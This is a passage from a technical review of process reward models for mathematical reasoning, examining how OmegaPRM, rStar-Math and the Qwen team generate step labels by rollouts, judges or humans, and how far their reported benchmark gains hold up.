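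Q is highest for rollouts that start from a promising node. It does not depend on whether the rollout is wrong, but the search uses only wrong rollouts because it is looking for an error. A wrong rollout from a promising node contains a mistake that the model usually avoids. Luo and colleagues expected a PRM to learn more from these mistakes, much as Lightman and colleagues had shown their labellers convincing wrong solutions first. The length factor has less effect, lowering Q by 19% for a rollout of 1,000 tokens and by 5% for one of 250 tokens. The team did not compare choosing rollouts by Q with choosing wrong rollouts at random, so the rule's contribution to the results is unknown.

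OmegaPRM is a form of Monte Carlo tree search, which DeepMind's AlphaGo used to choose moves in Go. A Go position offers at most 361 moves, but a language model can continue a solution in an unlimited number of ways, so OmegaPRM treats a few sampled completions as the available moves. AlphaGo walks down the tree from the root for each new search and passes the result back up, whereas OmegaPRM selects a stored rollout directly and updates only the nodes it has just checked. It stops searching on a question after 100 searches or when no candidate rollouts remain.

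### Turning edges into labels

Only an edge that covers a single step becomes a training example. The search in the example adds three edges to the tree: steps 1 to 4, steps 5 and 6, and step 7. The first two cover several steps, so the search yields only one training example, the wrong step 7. If the first error had been at step 6, the search would have checked after steps 4, 6 and 5, and yielded two training examples, the correct step 5 and the wrong step 6.

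Since every search begins with a wrong solution, a PRM's training data could contain few solutions that are correct throughout. *Unlocking Multimodal Mathematical Reasoning via Process Reward Model* (2025) applies the same binary search to about 553,000 wrong solutions to problems with images. Its training set also includes about 180,000 solutions that reach the right answer, with every step marked correct.

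OmegaPRM stops halving when a piece is shorter than one sixteenth of the average solution, even if the cut falls in the middle of an equation, so its steps are not always coherent steps of reasoning. Luo and colleagues noticed that many of Math-Shepherd's steps, which follow line breaks, were not very coherent either, and they guessed that a PRM doesn't need coherent steps. Such steps may be fine for predicting success, but their labels correspond less closely to what a teacher would mark as right or wrong.

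The team tried three ways of training the PRM on the results of the checks. Hard and soft labels work as in Math-Shepherd and MiPS. The third method, pairwise training, compares two possible next steps from the same node. If completions succeed at rates *p* and *q* after the two steps, the target probability that the first step is better is ½(1 + *p* − *q*). For rates of 0.75 and 0.25, the target is 0.75, although both steps would get a hard label of 1.

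The PRM trained on soft labels classified steps with 70.1% accuracy, compared with 64.2% for pairwise training and 63.3% for hard labels. These figures come from a small test set built from MATH test problems, and the paper does not explain how the team decided which steps were correct. If they used rollouts again, the test would favour a PRM that predicts success over one that detects mistakes. Zhang and colleagues later found that hard labels worked better once they had filtered their data.

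Luo and colleagues report that OmegaPRM is 75 times as efficient as labelling every step. With the same compute, it produced 15 million labels and the older method 200,000. This ratio compares the number of labels, not how much they improve the PRM. Luo and colleagues trained on a random tenth of the 15 million. Labels from one tree also share many opening steps, so a million of them probably contain less information than a million labels from separate solutions.

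It is also unclear why the ratio is so high. Halving cuts the rollouts for a 16-piece solution by a factor of four. The search limit allows at most 1.2 million searches on the 12,000 training questions. If the 15 million labels came from that run, each search produced at least 12.5 labels on average, even though a search makes only about four checks. So the total may include labels that the algorithm inferred from the position of the first error.

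### Taking the headline gain apart

According to the paper's abstract, OmegaPRM raised the accuracy of Gemini Pro, then one of Google's leading models, from 51% to 69.4% on MATH500. But the 51% is for one solution per problem, and the 69.4% is for a weighted vote among 64. The table separates the effect of voting from the effect of weighting the votes with a PRM. For every PRM in the table, a solution's vote is weighted by the product of its step scores.

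| Method | Gemini Pro, MATH500 | Gemma2 27B, MATH500 | Gemini Pro, GSM8K | Gemma2 27B, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One solution | 51% | 42.3% | 86.4% | 74.0% |
| Majority vote over 64 | 67.2% | 54.7% | 92.7% | 90.6% |
| Vote weighted by PRM trained on Math-Shepherd's public labels | 67.2% | 57.4% | 92.7% | 90.5% |
| Same, with labels remade by Gemini | 67.2% | 55.2% | 91.8% | 91.4% |
| Same, with human labels (PRM800K) | 67.6% | 57.2% | 92.9% | 91.7% |
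| Same, with OmegaPRM labels | 69.4% | 58.2% | 93.6% | 92.2% |
| OmegaPRM's gain over the vote, in points | 2.2 | 3.5 | 0.9 | 1.6 |
| Share of the total gain | 12% | 22% | 13% | 9% |

For Gemini Pro on MATH500, voting alone accounts for 16.2 of the 18.4 points gained. The PRM adds the other 2.2 points, or 11 problems out of 500. The PRM's share is largest for Gemma2 27B, a smaller open model from Google, on the same test, but voting alone still accounts for more than three quarters of that model's improvement.

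Part of the remaining gain comes from using any PRM at all. With Gemma2 on MATH500, a PRM trained on the public Math-Shepherd labels scores 2.7 points above majority voting, and OmegaPRM's labels add another 0.8. The comparison doesn't include an ORM, so we can't tell how much a verifier trained only on final answers would have gained.

The row with labels remade by Gemini is the most informative, because the team used its own model to label every step in the older way. On MATH500, these labels gained nothing over the vote for Gemini Pro and 0.5 points for Gemma2, while OmegaPRM's gained 2.2 and 3.5. The improvement therefore seems to come at least partly from the search, not only from the stronger completer. However, the remade dataset probably had 200,000 labels, while OmegaPRM's PRM learned from 1.5 million. The comparison is fair for a fixed compute budget, but it doesn't show whether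 OmegaPRM's labels were better or only more numerous.

OmegaPRM also did better than the human labels in all four columns, by 0.5 to 1.8 points. As with Math-Shepherd's similar result, this is weak evidence about which labels were more accurate, because the human-labelled solutions came from GPT-4.

### How much 500 problems can show

Differences of one or two points are hard to measure with 500 problems. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the standard error of a score *p* on *n* questions as √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For 69.4% on MATH500, this is 2.1 points, so the 95% confidence interval is about four points either way. Taken alone, that interval includes the majority vote's 67.2%.

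Comparing two methods on the same questions is more precise, because the same questions are easy or hard for both. Miller therefore recommends analyzing the difference in scores on each question. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) found that the standard error of the difference between two models is usually about as large as that of a single score. By this rule of thumb, OmegaPRM's 2.2-point lead is about one standard error, so it could easily be due to chance.

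The rule is probably too pessimistic here. The plain vote and the weighted vote use the same 64 solutions, so they should agree on most problems, and the standard error of the gain depends on how often they disagree. If OmegaPRM corrected 18 answers and spoiled 7, the net gain would be 11 problems with a standard error of one point, which would be fairly convincing. If it corrected 36 and spoiled 25, the net gain would be the same but the standard error would be 1.6 points. By Miller's formula, the gain passes the usual 5% threshold only if the two methods disagreed on about 30 problems or fewer. Luo and colleagues don't report the number of disagreements.

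The rest of their results are somewhat reassuring. OmegaPRM comes first in all four columns, and the team drew many subsets from 128 solutions per problem to see how much the results varied. As the number of samples grew, the other PRMs' performance gradually converged to that of majority voting, while OmegaPRM stayed ahead. Repeated draws reduce the noise from sampling solutions, which Wang found to be typically more than twice the noise from the choice of questions when comparing models on MATH500. But they don't show how the method would do on a different 500 questions. It seems likely that OmegaPRM has a small real advantage over voting, though its exact size is uncertain.

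### What the method needs from its base model

| Role | Model in OmegaPRM |
|---|---|
| Generator of the training solutions | Apparently Gemini Pro, after fine-tuning on mathematical instructions |
| Generator of the test solutions | The same Gemini Pro; Gemma2 27B, only pretrained and prompted with four examples |
| Completer | The generator of the training solutions, with eight completions per check |
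| Judge | None; a program compares final answers |
| Starting weights of the verifier | Pretrained checkpoints, before any fine-tuning on mathematics |

The generator and completer must be the same model in OmegaPRM, because each wrong completion can become the next solution to search. This model therefore determines which mistakes enter the training data and how they are labelled.

The model's success rate also determines which questions are used. Before the search, Luo and colleagues had the model attempt each of the 12,000 training questions 32 times. They discarded the questions it never solved or always solved, because the hardest questions tend to produce false negative labels and the easiest tend to produce false positives.

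The filter discards some questions the model can occasionally solve. A question the model solves 1% of the time has a 72% chance of being thrown out, and one it solves 10% of the time has a 3% chance. The filter still ties the dataset closely to one model's ability. A weaker model would lose more of the hard questions, and a much stronger one would have few MATH questions left to learn from.

This filtering probably does little harm to benchmark performance. A verifier makes no difference on a test problem when a model's 64 solutions are all wrong or all right, and the remaining questions resemble those where choosing among solutions can make a difference. However, the method provides no step labels for problems the model can't solve.

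OmegaPRM needs somebody to supply questions and answers, because every check compares completions with a known answer. Here, both came from the MATH training set. AlphaGo Zero, which inspired the method, could learn from the rules of Go because they determine who has won. The abstract describes the whole process as running "without any human intervention or supervision", but Luo and colleagues qualify this in their limitations section and accept that the need for known answers rules out open-ended tasks for now.

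It is harder to tell how well the method works with a weaker base model, because the original team released no code. Wang, Fang and colleagues wrote an open version for *OpenR* (2024) and used it to build a public dataset. In *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a PRM trained on labels from that code and a 7B completer did worse than majority voting in all nine MATH500 settings.

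### Spending rollouts where they are needed

OmegaPRM generates eight completions for every check, however clear the result. *From Static to Dynamic* (Ma, Qi and colleagues, 2025) introduces a refinement, Adaptive Monte Carlo Search, that varies the number. The algorithm starts with six completions from a step and sorts them into three groups by length and by the probability the model assigned to their text. It then estimates each group's success rate with a confidence interval and generates more completions for the group with the widest interval. It stops when the estimates are precise enough or it reaches 32 completions.

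Steps with a success rate between 40% and 60% got 20 completions on average, and those below 20% or above 80% got about seven. This division is sensible because estimating a 50% success rate from 20 completions gives a standard error of about 11 points, about the same as estimating a 90% rate from seven. The extra completions matter most for soft labels, which depend on the exact rate.

Ma and colleagues also changed the selection rule. OmegaPRM always adds Q and U with the same weights, while their version uses (1 − *w*)Q + *w*U, where *w* = e^(−*t*/*T*) shrinks as the number of iterations *t* grows, and *T* controls how fast it shrinks. Early searches therefore spread out over the tree, and later ones concentrate on the rollouts with the highest values.

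The team used this method to label about 200,000 partial solutions and trained a PRM on them, starting from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct. Their main results leave out majority voting, so they can't be broken down the way OmegaPRM's can, but they include a verifier from the same model family trained on the human labels of PRM800K. In best-of-4 with four generators, the new PRM beat that verifier by an average of 3.5 points on MATH500, 1.9 on a set of Olympiad problems and about one on Omni-MATH, another competition set.

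The largest margin, on MATH500, is also the least reliable. Ma and colleagues write that they took their training problems from MATH500 and GSM8K, and they test on both. If this is accurate, the PRM had already been trained on labelled solutions to the MATH500 test problems.

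## Small models that generate their own step labels: rStar-Math

OmegaPRM relied on Gemini Pro to write and complete its solutions. In *rStar-Math*, Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) at Microsoft Research Asia wanted small models to do this work themselves. They had a 7-billion-parameter model search for solutions, trained a new generator and a new verifier on the results, and repeated the search with the improved pair. After four rounds, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH500 had risen from 58.8% to 90.0%, level with OpenAI's o1-mini, a strong reasoning model of the time. They describe this in the abstract as happening "without distillation from superior models", meaning without training on a stronger model's outputs, but the first round did train on such outputs.

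### Searching with code

The team collected 747,000 problems with known answers, mostly from public datasets. For each problem, a tree search builds solutions one step at a time:

1. The generator proposes eight candidates for the next step. Each is a piece of Python code with the reasoning written as a comment.
2. An interpreter runs each candidate together with the code from the earlier steps. The search discards candidates that fail to run.
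3. The search picks one of the rest and continues from it, for up to 16 steps, until it reaches an answer.
4. A program compares the answer with the known one. Every step on the path receives +1 if the answer is right and −1 if it is wrong.
5. The search goes back to the question and starts another path, normally 16 times per problem.

A step's value, Q(*s*), is its total score divided by its number of visits, *N*(*s*). A step on five paths, four of them successful, has a value of (4 − 1)/5 = 0.6. In step 3, the search picks the candidate with the highest

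Q(*s*) + *c* × √(ln *N*(parent) / *N*(*s*)), with *c* = 2

As in OmegaPRM, the second term favours rarely tried candidates.

Running the code catches broken programs and prevents slips in arithmetic, but it doesn't check the reasoning in the comments. For example, Guan and colleagues present one solution as a correct proof that if *pt* + *a* is a perfect square, where *p* is prime, then *a*^((*p* − 1)/2) − 1 is divisible by *p*. The program defines three variables and prints the conclusion, with the argument written in comments, so it would run whatever the comments contained. The statement is false when *p* divides *a*. With *p* = 3, *a* = 3 and *t* = 2, *pt* + *a* is 9, a perfect square, but 3 − 1 = 2 is not divisible by 3.

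### Learning from pairs of steps

When sixteen paths spread over a branching tree, many steps get only a few visits, so their values are rough. A step that succeeds on all three of its visits has a value of 1, but one failure among the three would have lowered it to 0.33. Either way, it ranks above a step that failed every time. Guan and colleagues therefore use the values only to rank steps, and train a process preference model (PPM) on the rankings.

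At each point in a solution, they take the two candidates with the highest values that led to a right answer and the two with the lowest values that led to a wrong one. Except at the final answer, all four follow the same earlier steps. This gives four pairs of a better and a worse step, and training minimizes the average of

−log σ(*r*(better) − *r*(worse)), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*))

Here *r* is the PPM's score, between −1 and 1. If the better step scores 0.6 and the worse one −0.2, the gap is 0.8, σ(0.8) is 0.69, and the loss is 0.37. The loss falls as the gap widens. OmegaPRM's pairwise training derived its target from the difference in success rates, while the PPM's training doesn't use the size of that difference.

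This makes training less sensitive to imprecise values, but the ranking still comes from final answers, so it can favour a wrong step from which the search often recovers. The scores are also hard to interpret as judgements of correctness. In one correct solution, the PPM scored the first step, which only sets up the variables, at −0.46 and a later step at 1.0.

### Four rounds

For each round, the table lists the model that ran the search and the accuracy of the generator trained on the results, measured with one answer per problem. The 2024 AIME has 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 percentage points.

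| Round | Model that searched | Problems solved | New generator, MATH500 | New generator, AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | – | 58.8% | 0.0% |
| 1 | DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, 236B | 60.2% | 69.6% | 3.3% |
| 2 | 7B generator from round 1 | 66.6% | 73.6% | 10.0% |
| 3 | 7B generator and PPM from round 2 | 77.9% | 75.8% | 16.7% |
| 4 | 7B generator and PPM from round 3 | 90.3% | 78.4% | 26.7% |

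In every round, the team trained the new generator from the original Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the two best correct solutions to each problem, so the improvement in later generators comes from better data. The new PPM starts from the new generator's weights. The first PPM was unreliable because the team could run only eight paths per problem with the large model. From round 3 on, the PPM gives each new step a starting value, which steers the search before any path reaches an answer.

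The rise in problems solved is partly due to more searching. In round 4, Guan and colleagues made 64 and then up to 128 further attempts at problems still unsolved after the first 16 paths. They stopped there because the answer key was wrong for 19 of the 20 unsolved problems they checked by hand.

### The teacher in round 1

DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, which wrote all the solutions for the first round, has more than 30 times as many parameters as the model trained on them. It scored 75.3% on MATH500 and 13.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 58.8% and 0.0% for the base model. Training the small model on its solutions is distillation in the ordinary sense. The first round also used the most compute, running on 80 H100 chips for about two weeks, or some 1,100 chip-days. The other three rounds together took about 800 chip-days on older A100s. GPT-4 also supplied some of the problems and their answers.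 Guan and colleagues nevertheless kept the phrase about distillation when they published the paper at a conference in July 2025.

| Role | Model in rStar-Math |
|---|---|
| Generator of the training solutions | DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct (236B) in round 1; fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B afterwards |
| Generator of the test solutions | Four fine-tuned models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters |
| Completer | The same model as the generator, since each search path runs to an answer |
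| Judge | None; a program compares final answers and an interpreter runs the code |
| Starting weights of the verifier | The 7B generator trained in the same round |

The final generator beat the teacher on both tests, scoring 78.4% on MATH500 and 26.7% on AIME. So once a stronger model has supplied the first solutions, a 7B model can improve on them with search and an answer key. The team did not run the first round with the 7B model itself, so the experiment can't show whether the teacher was necessary.

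It is also unclear how much mathematics the teacher taught. *HS-STaR* (2025), another study of self-training, reports 72.0% on MATH500 and 17.2% on AIME 2024 for the same base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The two papers almost agree on the instruction-tuned version (82.6% and 82.8% on MATH500), so the gap probably comes from how each team prompted the base model. Measured against the higher baseline, the final generator gained 6.4 points on MATH500 instead of 19.6, and the round 1 generator was worse than the base model. If so, the teacher may have mainly taught the format of the code steps.

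### One answer against many

Only Qwen2.5-Math-7B went through the four rounds. The team trained the three other starting models on the solutions from that model's last round and paired them with its final PPM. With search, the system generates several complete solutions, or trajectories, and picks one by its PPM score.

| Starting model and test | Untrained, one answer | Trained, one answer | Search, 8 trajectories (16 on AIME) | Search, 64 trajectories |
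|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi3-mini-Instruct (3.8B), MATH500 | 41.4% | 68.0% | 85.4% | 86.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, MATH500 | 51.2% | 74.8% | 87.8% | 88.6% |
| Qwen2-Math-7B, MATH500 | 53.4% | 73.8% | 88.2% | 88.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH500 | 58.8% | 78.4% | 89.4% | 90.0% |
| Phi3-mini-Instruct (3.8B), AIME | 3.3% | 10.0% | 40.0% | 43.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, AIME | 0.0% | 13.3% | 46.7% | 46.7% |
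| Qwen2-Math-7B, AIME | 3.3% | 16.7% | 43.3% | 46.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, AIME | 0.0% | 26.7% | 50.0% | 53.3% |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B's headline score of 90.0% includes 19.6 points gained from training and 11.6 from search. Eight trajectories are enough for nearly all of the gain from search. On AIME, search doubles the number of problems solved from 8 to 16.

A trajectory takes many more tokens than an ordinary sample because the system generates 32 candidates at every step and discards most of them. One trajectory takes about 5,500 tokens on MATH500 and 15,700 on AIME, so 64 trajectories take about a million tokens per AIME problem.

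Guan and colleagues don't report a majority-vote score for the same number of samples, so it is unclear how much of the gain from search a vote alone would have achieved. The reported scores may even include a vote. In the paper, Guan and colleagues describe picking the single best trajectory, but in the instructions for their released code, they write that the final score comes from a majority vote among the trajectories with the highest rewards.

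The closest available comparison is with Alibaba's system, in which Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct writes as many solutions as rStar-Math does and a 72B ORM chooses among them. It scored 88.4% on MATH500, one point below rStar-Math, but only 26.7% on AIME, where rStar-Math scored 50.0%. rStar-Math's advantage is almost entirely on AIME, the harder test. The comparison is imperfect, though, because rStar-Math could also run code and used more tokens per solution.

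### The preference model and the training data

To test the PPM, which learns from pairs, the team kept the final generator and changed the verifier. One alternative, a PRM trained to predict the step values directly, scored 88.2% on MATH500 and 46.7% on AIME, compared with 89.4% and 50.0% for the PPM. The differences amount to six problems out of 500 and one out of 30. The PPM was also ahead on the five other benchmarks, by 0.4 to 2.5 points, so its small advantage is probably real.

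An ORM did much worse, with 82.6% on MATH500 and 26.7% on AIME, the same AIME score as a single answer without any verifier. However, the ORM could only choose among finished solutions, while the two step verifiers also steered the search, so the 6.8-point gap on MATH500 reflects the combined effect of step scores and tree search.

In a second experiment, the team fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B on different sets of solutions and measured single-answer accuracy. Training on correct solutions sampled at random from the round 3 generator gave 72.4% on MATH500 and 10.0% on AIME. When an ORM picked the best of 32 samples, the scores were 73.4% and 13.3%. Solutions from the guided search raised them to 78.4% and 26.7%. Step scores seem to help here too, by finding better solutions to train on. But a search with up to 128 extra attempts also solves problems that 32 samples may miss, probably the hardest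 ones.

By a rough comparison, most of the improvement in accuracy with search after the first round came from the PPM rather than the generator. With the generator and PPM from round 1, the system scored 75.2% on MATH500 and 10.0% on AIME. Replacing only the PPM with the final one raised these scores to 87.0% and 43.3%, and replacing the generator too raised them to 89.4% and 50.0%.

### Does the starting model still matter?

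Before training, the four models' scores on MATH500 spanned a range of 17.4 points. Training narrowed the range to 10.4 points, and search with 64 trajectories narrowed it to 3.6. On AIME, the final range was still 10 points, or three problems. Guan and colleagues conclude that the reward model largely determines the final score once the generator is reasonably good.

But all four systems used the same 7B verifier, which came from the strongest of the four starting models, and the other three generators were trained on that model's solutions. The convergence shows that weaker models can use a stronger model's verifier and data, but not that Phi3-mini could have produced either itself.

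The generator also matters more than the narrow range suggests. In an online discussion of *rStar-Math*, the team reported pairing the 7B PPM with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a much larger general model that they had not trained on their solutions. The pair scored 85.0% on MATH500 and 36.7% on AIME, less than the trained 7B model. The team chose the general model because the mathematical version had trouble following the instructions for writing code steps. They also said they had removed a few hundred training problems that might overlap with the tests, but this does not address any overlap in the Qwen2.5 models' earlier training data.

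An earlier method better shows what happens when each model has to improve by itself. *AlphaMath Almost Zero* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2024) adds an output layer to a language model so that it can act as a value model as well as a generator. Tree search on 15,000 questions with known answers produces solutions and step values, and the model trains on both for three rounds. The method uses no larger teacher model, though the prompt in the first round includes two worked examples.

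With DeepSeekMath-Base-7B, AlphaMath raised single-answer accuracy on MATH from 33.2% to 53.6%. Majority voting over five samples reached 61.8%. A search that sampled five candidates at each step and kept the one with the highest value reached 62.8%, and keeping three partial solutions at a time raised this to 66.3%. Voting therefore gave about two thirds of the best search's gain over a single answer.

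A small model can evidently start the loop without a larger one, but its final score depends on its earlier training. With the same method and search, Llama3, which had no special mathematical training, rose from 18.7% to 41.9%, while a version of DeepSeekMath already trained on 27,000 worked solutions rose from 56.1% to 68.6%. The final scores were nearly 27 points apart, compared with 3.6 for the models that shared rStar-Math's data and verifier.

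### Even smaller models

*SAPO* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) applies self-training to models with 0.5 to 2 billion parameters and labels steps with a third to a half of the computation needed to check every step. The verifier scores each step of a solution, and the largest drop between neighbouring scores marks the suspected first error. The generator then completes the solution from just before and just after that step, and the outcomes confirm or correct the label. These checks are necessary because even in the third round of training, more than half of the verifier's initial labels on grade-school problems were wrong. The verifier trains on the corrected labels, and its scores are used to select better and worse solutions for training the generator.

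| Starting model, GSM8K, one answer | Fine-tuned on human solutions | Trained on its own correct answers | Outcome-based reinforcement learning | SAPO, three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-0.5B | 34.2% | 40.8% | 46.2% | 41.6% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 22.1% | 29.0% | 26.5% | 34.2% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 39.1% | 48.7% | 44.7% | 49.7% |

SAPO did best with two of the three models, but reinforcement learning on final answers alone scored 4.6 points higher with Qwen. Replacing the step labels with labels based only on the final answer lowered accuracy by 2.0 points for Qwen and 1.8 for Llama. The step signal therefore accounts for about a quarter of SAPO's gain over fine-tuning for Qwen and 15% for Llama.

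All these methods rely on an answer key, which stops errors from building up between rounds. In *Questioning the Questions*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied R-Zero, a method in which a model trains on its own questions and takes its most common answer as correct. With Qwen3-4B-Base, average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks rose from 46.2% to 49.1% by the third round, then fell to 34.6% by the tenth. More and more of the questions were invalid, for example because they lacked a necessary condition. When the team trained the model to reject such questions, it kept improving for all ten rounds. As in rStar-Math, though, the process began with a stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which labelled the first examples of valid and invalid questions.

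The Microsoft group has since moved away from step labels. Shang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *rStar2-Agent*, trained a 14B model by reinforcement learning with a reward only for the final answer, and it scored 80.6% on AIME 2024 without a separate verifier. The model is larger than those in rStar-Math and can use the results of its code as it reasons, so the result does not directly test the value of step labels. The answer-only reward also had the familiar weakness of tolerating faulty intermediate steps. With the standard algorithm, about 10% of the code calls in a 14B model's correct solutions still contained errors. To address this, Shang and colleagues sampled extra solutions and favoured the correct ones with the fewest code errors, so the interpreter still influenced which intermediate steps the model learned from.

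## The Qwen team's comparison of rollout, judge and human labels

Math-Shepherd, OmegaPRM and rStar-Math evaluated their verifiers mostly by the answers they helped select. In January 2025, Zhang and colleagues on Alibaba's Qwen team also tested whether verifiers could find wrong steps. Their best PRMs trained on rollout labels were slightly better at selecting answers than one trained on human labels, but much worse at finding errors. The team concluded that rollout labels and best-of-N testing were both flawed, and started using a judge to filter the labels.

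### A large trial with rollout labels

The team first followed the Math-Shepherd recipe with more data and stronger models. They collected about 500,000 problems with known answers and had Qwen mathematics models with 7 and 72 billion parameters write six to eight solutions to each. A Qwen model of the same size then completed each solution eight times from every step. The team trained one PRM on hard labels and one on soft labels. They left out the steps after the first one labelled wrong, because it is hard to say whether a step that builds on an error is correct.

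With the product rule, neither PRM beat majority voting in best-of-8. The PRM trained on hard labels scored 65.5% and the one trained on soft labels 64.4%, against 66.2% for majority voting. On ProcessBench, both had an average F1 of 40.2, while a PRM trained on the human labels of PRM800K, a smaller dataset, scored 56.5.

The average scores combine very different results on easy and hard problems. On the grade-school part of ProcessBench, the hard-label PRM scored 77.0 against 68.2 for the human-label PRM, but on the Olympiad problems from OlympiadBench it scored 17.9 against 50.7. There it identified the first wrong step in only 13% of flawed solutions and approved only 28% of correct ones, so leniency alone doesn't explain its low score. False negative labels, which are common on hard problems, probably explain part of it.

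### The same solutions with two kinds of label

Next, the team labelled a set of 860,000 solutions twice, once with rollouts and once with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as a judge. The judge read the problem and the solution, wrote an analysis of each step and stopped at the first error. Its prompt did not include the known answer. The table also shows the PRM trained on human labels.

| | Rollout labels | Judge labels | Human labels (PRM800K) |
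|---|---|---|---|
| Training examples | 860,000 | The same 860,000 | 264,000 |
| Generator of the training solutions | Qwen2-Math-Instruct | Qwen2-Math-Instruct | GPT-4 |
| Completer | Qwen2.5-Math-Instruct, eight completions per step | None | None |
| Judge | None | Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | None; people did this |
| Starting weights of the verifier | Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct |
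| Best-of-8, seven benchmarks | 65.9% | 65.3% | 64.9% |
| ProcessBench F1, GSM8K | 74.0 | 60.9 | 68.2 |
| ProcessBench F1, MATH | 47.3 | 49.5 | 62.6 |
| ProcessBench F1, OlympiadBench | 19.4 | 39.4 | 50.7 |
| ProcessBench F1, Omni-MATH | 19.8 | 36.1 | 44.3 |
| ProcessBench F1, average | 40.1 | 46.5 | 56.5 |

Training the PRM on judge labels instead of rollout labels raised its ProcessBench score by 6.4 points, with all of the gain on the harder problems. This comparison is fair because only the labels differ. Human labels raised the score another 10 points with less than a third as many examples, but they were for different solutions, which may account for some of the gain. Although the human labels covered only MATH problems, the PRM trained on them learned to find errors in solutions to Olympiad problems.

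The order is reversed in best-of-8, but the three PRMs score within one point of each other and all score below majority voting (66.2%).

The judge was also better at finding errors than the PRM trained on its labels. In *ProcessBench*, Zheng and colleagues measured an F1 of 61.2 for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, using the majority of eight judgements per solution. That PRM scored about 15 points lower. A 7B model that scores each step directly apparently can't find all the errors that a 72B model finds by writing out an analysis.

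These experiments also help separate the effect of the labels from that of the starting weights. The original Math-Shepherd PRM, built on the older Mistral-7B, scored 31.5 on ProcessBench. When Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct on the same public labels, it scored 28.9, so better starting weights did not help. The same Qwen model scored 56.5 when trained on human labels. For finding errors, then, the labels matter a great deal, and a strong base model helps mainly by producing better ones.

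### Correct steps and promising steps

Zhang and colleagues attribute the weakness of rollout labels to the difference between a PRM and a value model. A PRM should say whether a step is correct, which doesn't depend on who continues the solution. A value model estimates

V(*s*) = the probability that the completer reaches the known answer from partial solution *s*

The share of successful rollouts, *k*/*N*, is an estimate of V(*s*), which is why a verifier trained on rollout labels becomes a value model.

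A wrong step can have a high V(*s*) if the completer tends to repair it, and a correct step can have a low one. Suppose a completer solves an Olympiad problem 5% of the time. A correct first step that only introduces the variables leaves the completer's chance of success at about 5%, so all eight completions fail in about 66% of cases and the step gets a hard label of 0. More completions make the estimate of V(*s*) more precise, but V(*s*) still doesn't measure whether the step is correct.

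Zheng and colleagues, several of whom also worked on the audit, had already raised two objections to rollout labels in December 2024. They argued that the labels depend on the model that produces them, so they may not suit solutions by other models. They also objected that a completion can reach the right answer through wrong steps and still count as a success.

Zhang and colleagues found that requiring more successful completions before calling a step correct made the results worse. F1 fell from 40.2 when one success in eight was enough to 29.5 when all eight completions had to succeed. Best-of-8 accuracy also fell, from 65.5% to 64.4%. A stricter rule removes some false positives but adds false negatives, especially on hard problems. The team tested only fixed thresholds. A threshold that depends on how often the completer solves the whole problem, like the one Sun, Du and colleagues use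 in their training-data framework, might do better.

### Three faults in best-of-N

Best-of-N counts a verifier's selection as correct if the final answer is right, even if the solution contains wrong steps. The team's annotators checked solutions by Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct that reached the right answer and found wrong steps in 5.1% of those for GSM8K, 11.9% for MATH, 27.4% for OlympiadBench and 43.4% for Omni-MATH. A perfect step checker would give these solutions low scores. When every solution with the right answer contains a wrong step, the checker may not rank any of them above solutions with wrong answers, which lowers its best-of-N accuracy.

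A verifier that overlooks such errors has an advantage. ProcessBench contains 521 solutions with a right answer and a wrong step. The PRM trained on the team's rollout labels located the first error in 22.2% of them, compared with 26.2% for judge labels and 38.2% for human labels. Zhang and colleagues call this order the complete opposite of the best-of-8 ranking. But the PRM trained on Math-Shepherd's public labels was last on both measures, with 3.8% on these solutions and 64.3% in best-of-8. The percentages are rough because they average the four parts of the test equally, and the GSM8K part has only seven such solutions. A change in the result on one of those seven moves the average by 3.6 points, nearly the whole 4-point difference between rollout and judge labels.

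The third fault is that some PRMs often give their lowest score to the final step, which normally states the answer. Under the product or minimum rule, the lowest step score largely determines how a solution ranks. For four of the 11 PRMs the team examined, this score fell on the final step in more than 40% of solutions. In an eight-step solution, chance alone would put it there 12.5% of the time. The four were the released Math-Shepherd PRM (44.5%), Skywork-PRM-7B (42.2%) and two EurusPRM models (52.9% and 54.6%), which derive step scores from a model trained only on final answers. The team argues that optimizing a PRM for best-of-N produces something close to an ORM.

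Rollout labels alone can't explain this pattern. The original PRM trained on Math-Shepherd's labels gave its lowest score to the final step in 44.5% of solutions, but the Qwen model trained on the same labels did so in only 9.8%. The starting weights or the details of training must also matter.

### Why the last step's score can work better

Training on rollout labels produces a value model, so the last step's score is the natural one to use. Scores for early steps mostly reflect how hard the remaining work is.

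For example, suppose a value model scores the steps of a difficult but correct solution 0.3, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.95. An easier solution to the same problem goes wrong at the end, and its steps score 0.8, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.35. The products are 0.08 and 0.16, and the minimums are 0.3 and 0.35, so both rules select the wrong solution. Comparing only the last scores, 0.95 and 0.35, selects the right one.

Zhang and colleagues compared the three rules on the same best-of-8 test, where majority voting scored 66.2%:

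| Training labels | Minimum | Product | Last step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts, hard labels, 860,000 examples | 64.1% | 65.9% | 66.7% |
| Rollouts, hard labels, 3 million examples | 64.0% | 65.5% | 66.9% |
| Rollouts, soft labels, 3 million examples | 63.7% | 64.4% | 65.5% |
| Math-Shepherd's public labels | 64.9% | 64.3% | 65.4% |
| Judge labels | 65.6% | 65.3% | 65.3% |
| Human labels | 65.6% | 64.9% | 64.7% |

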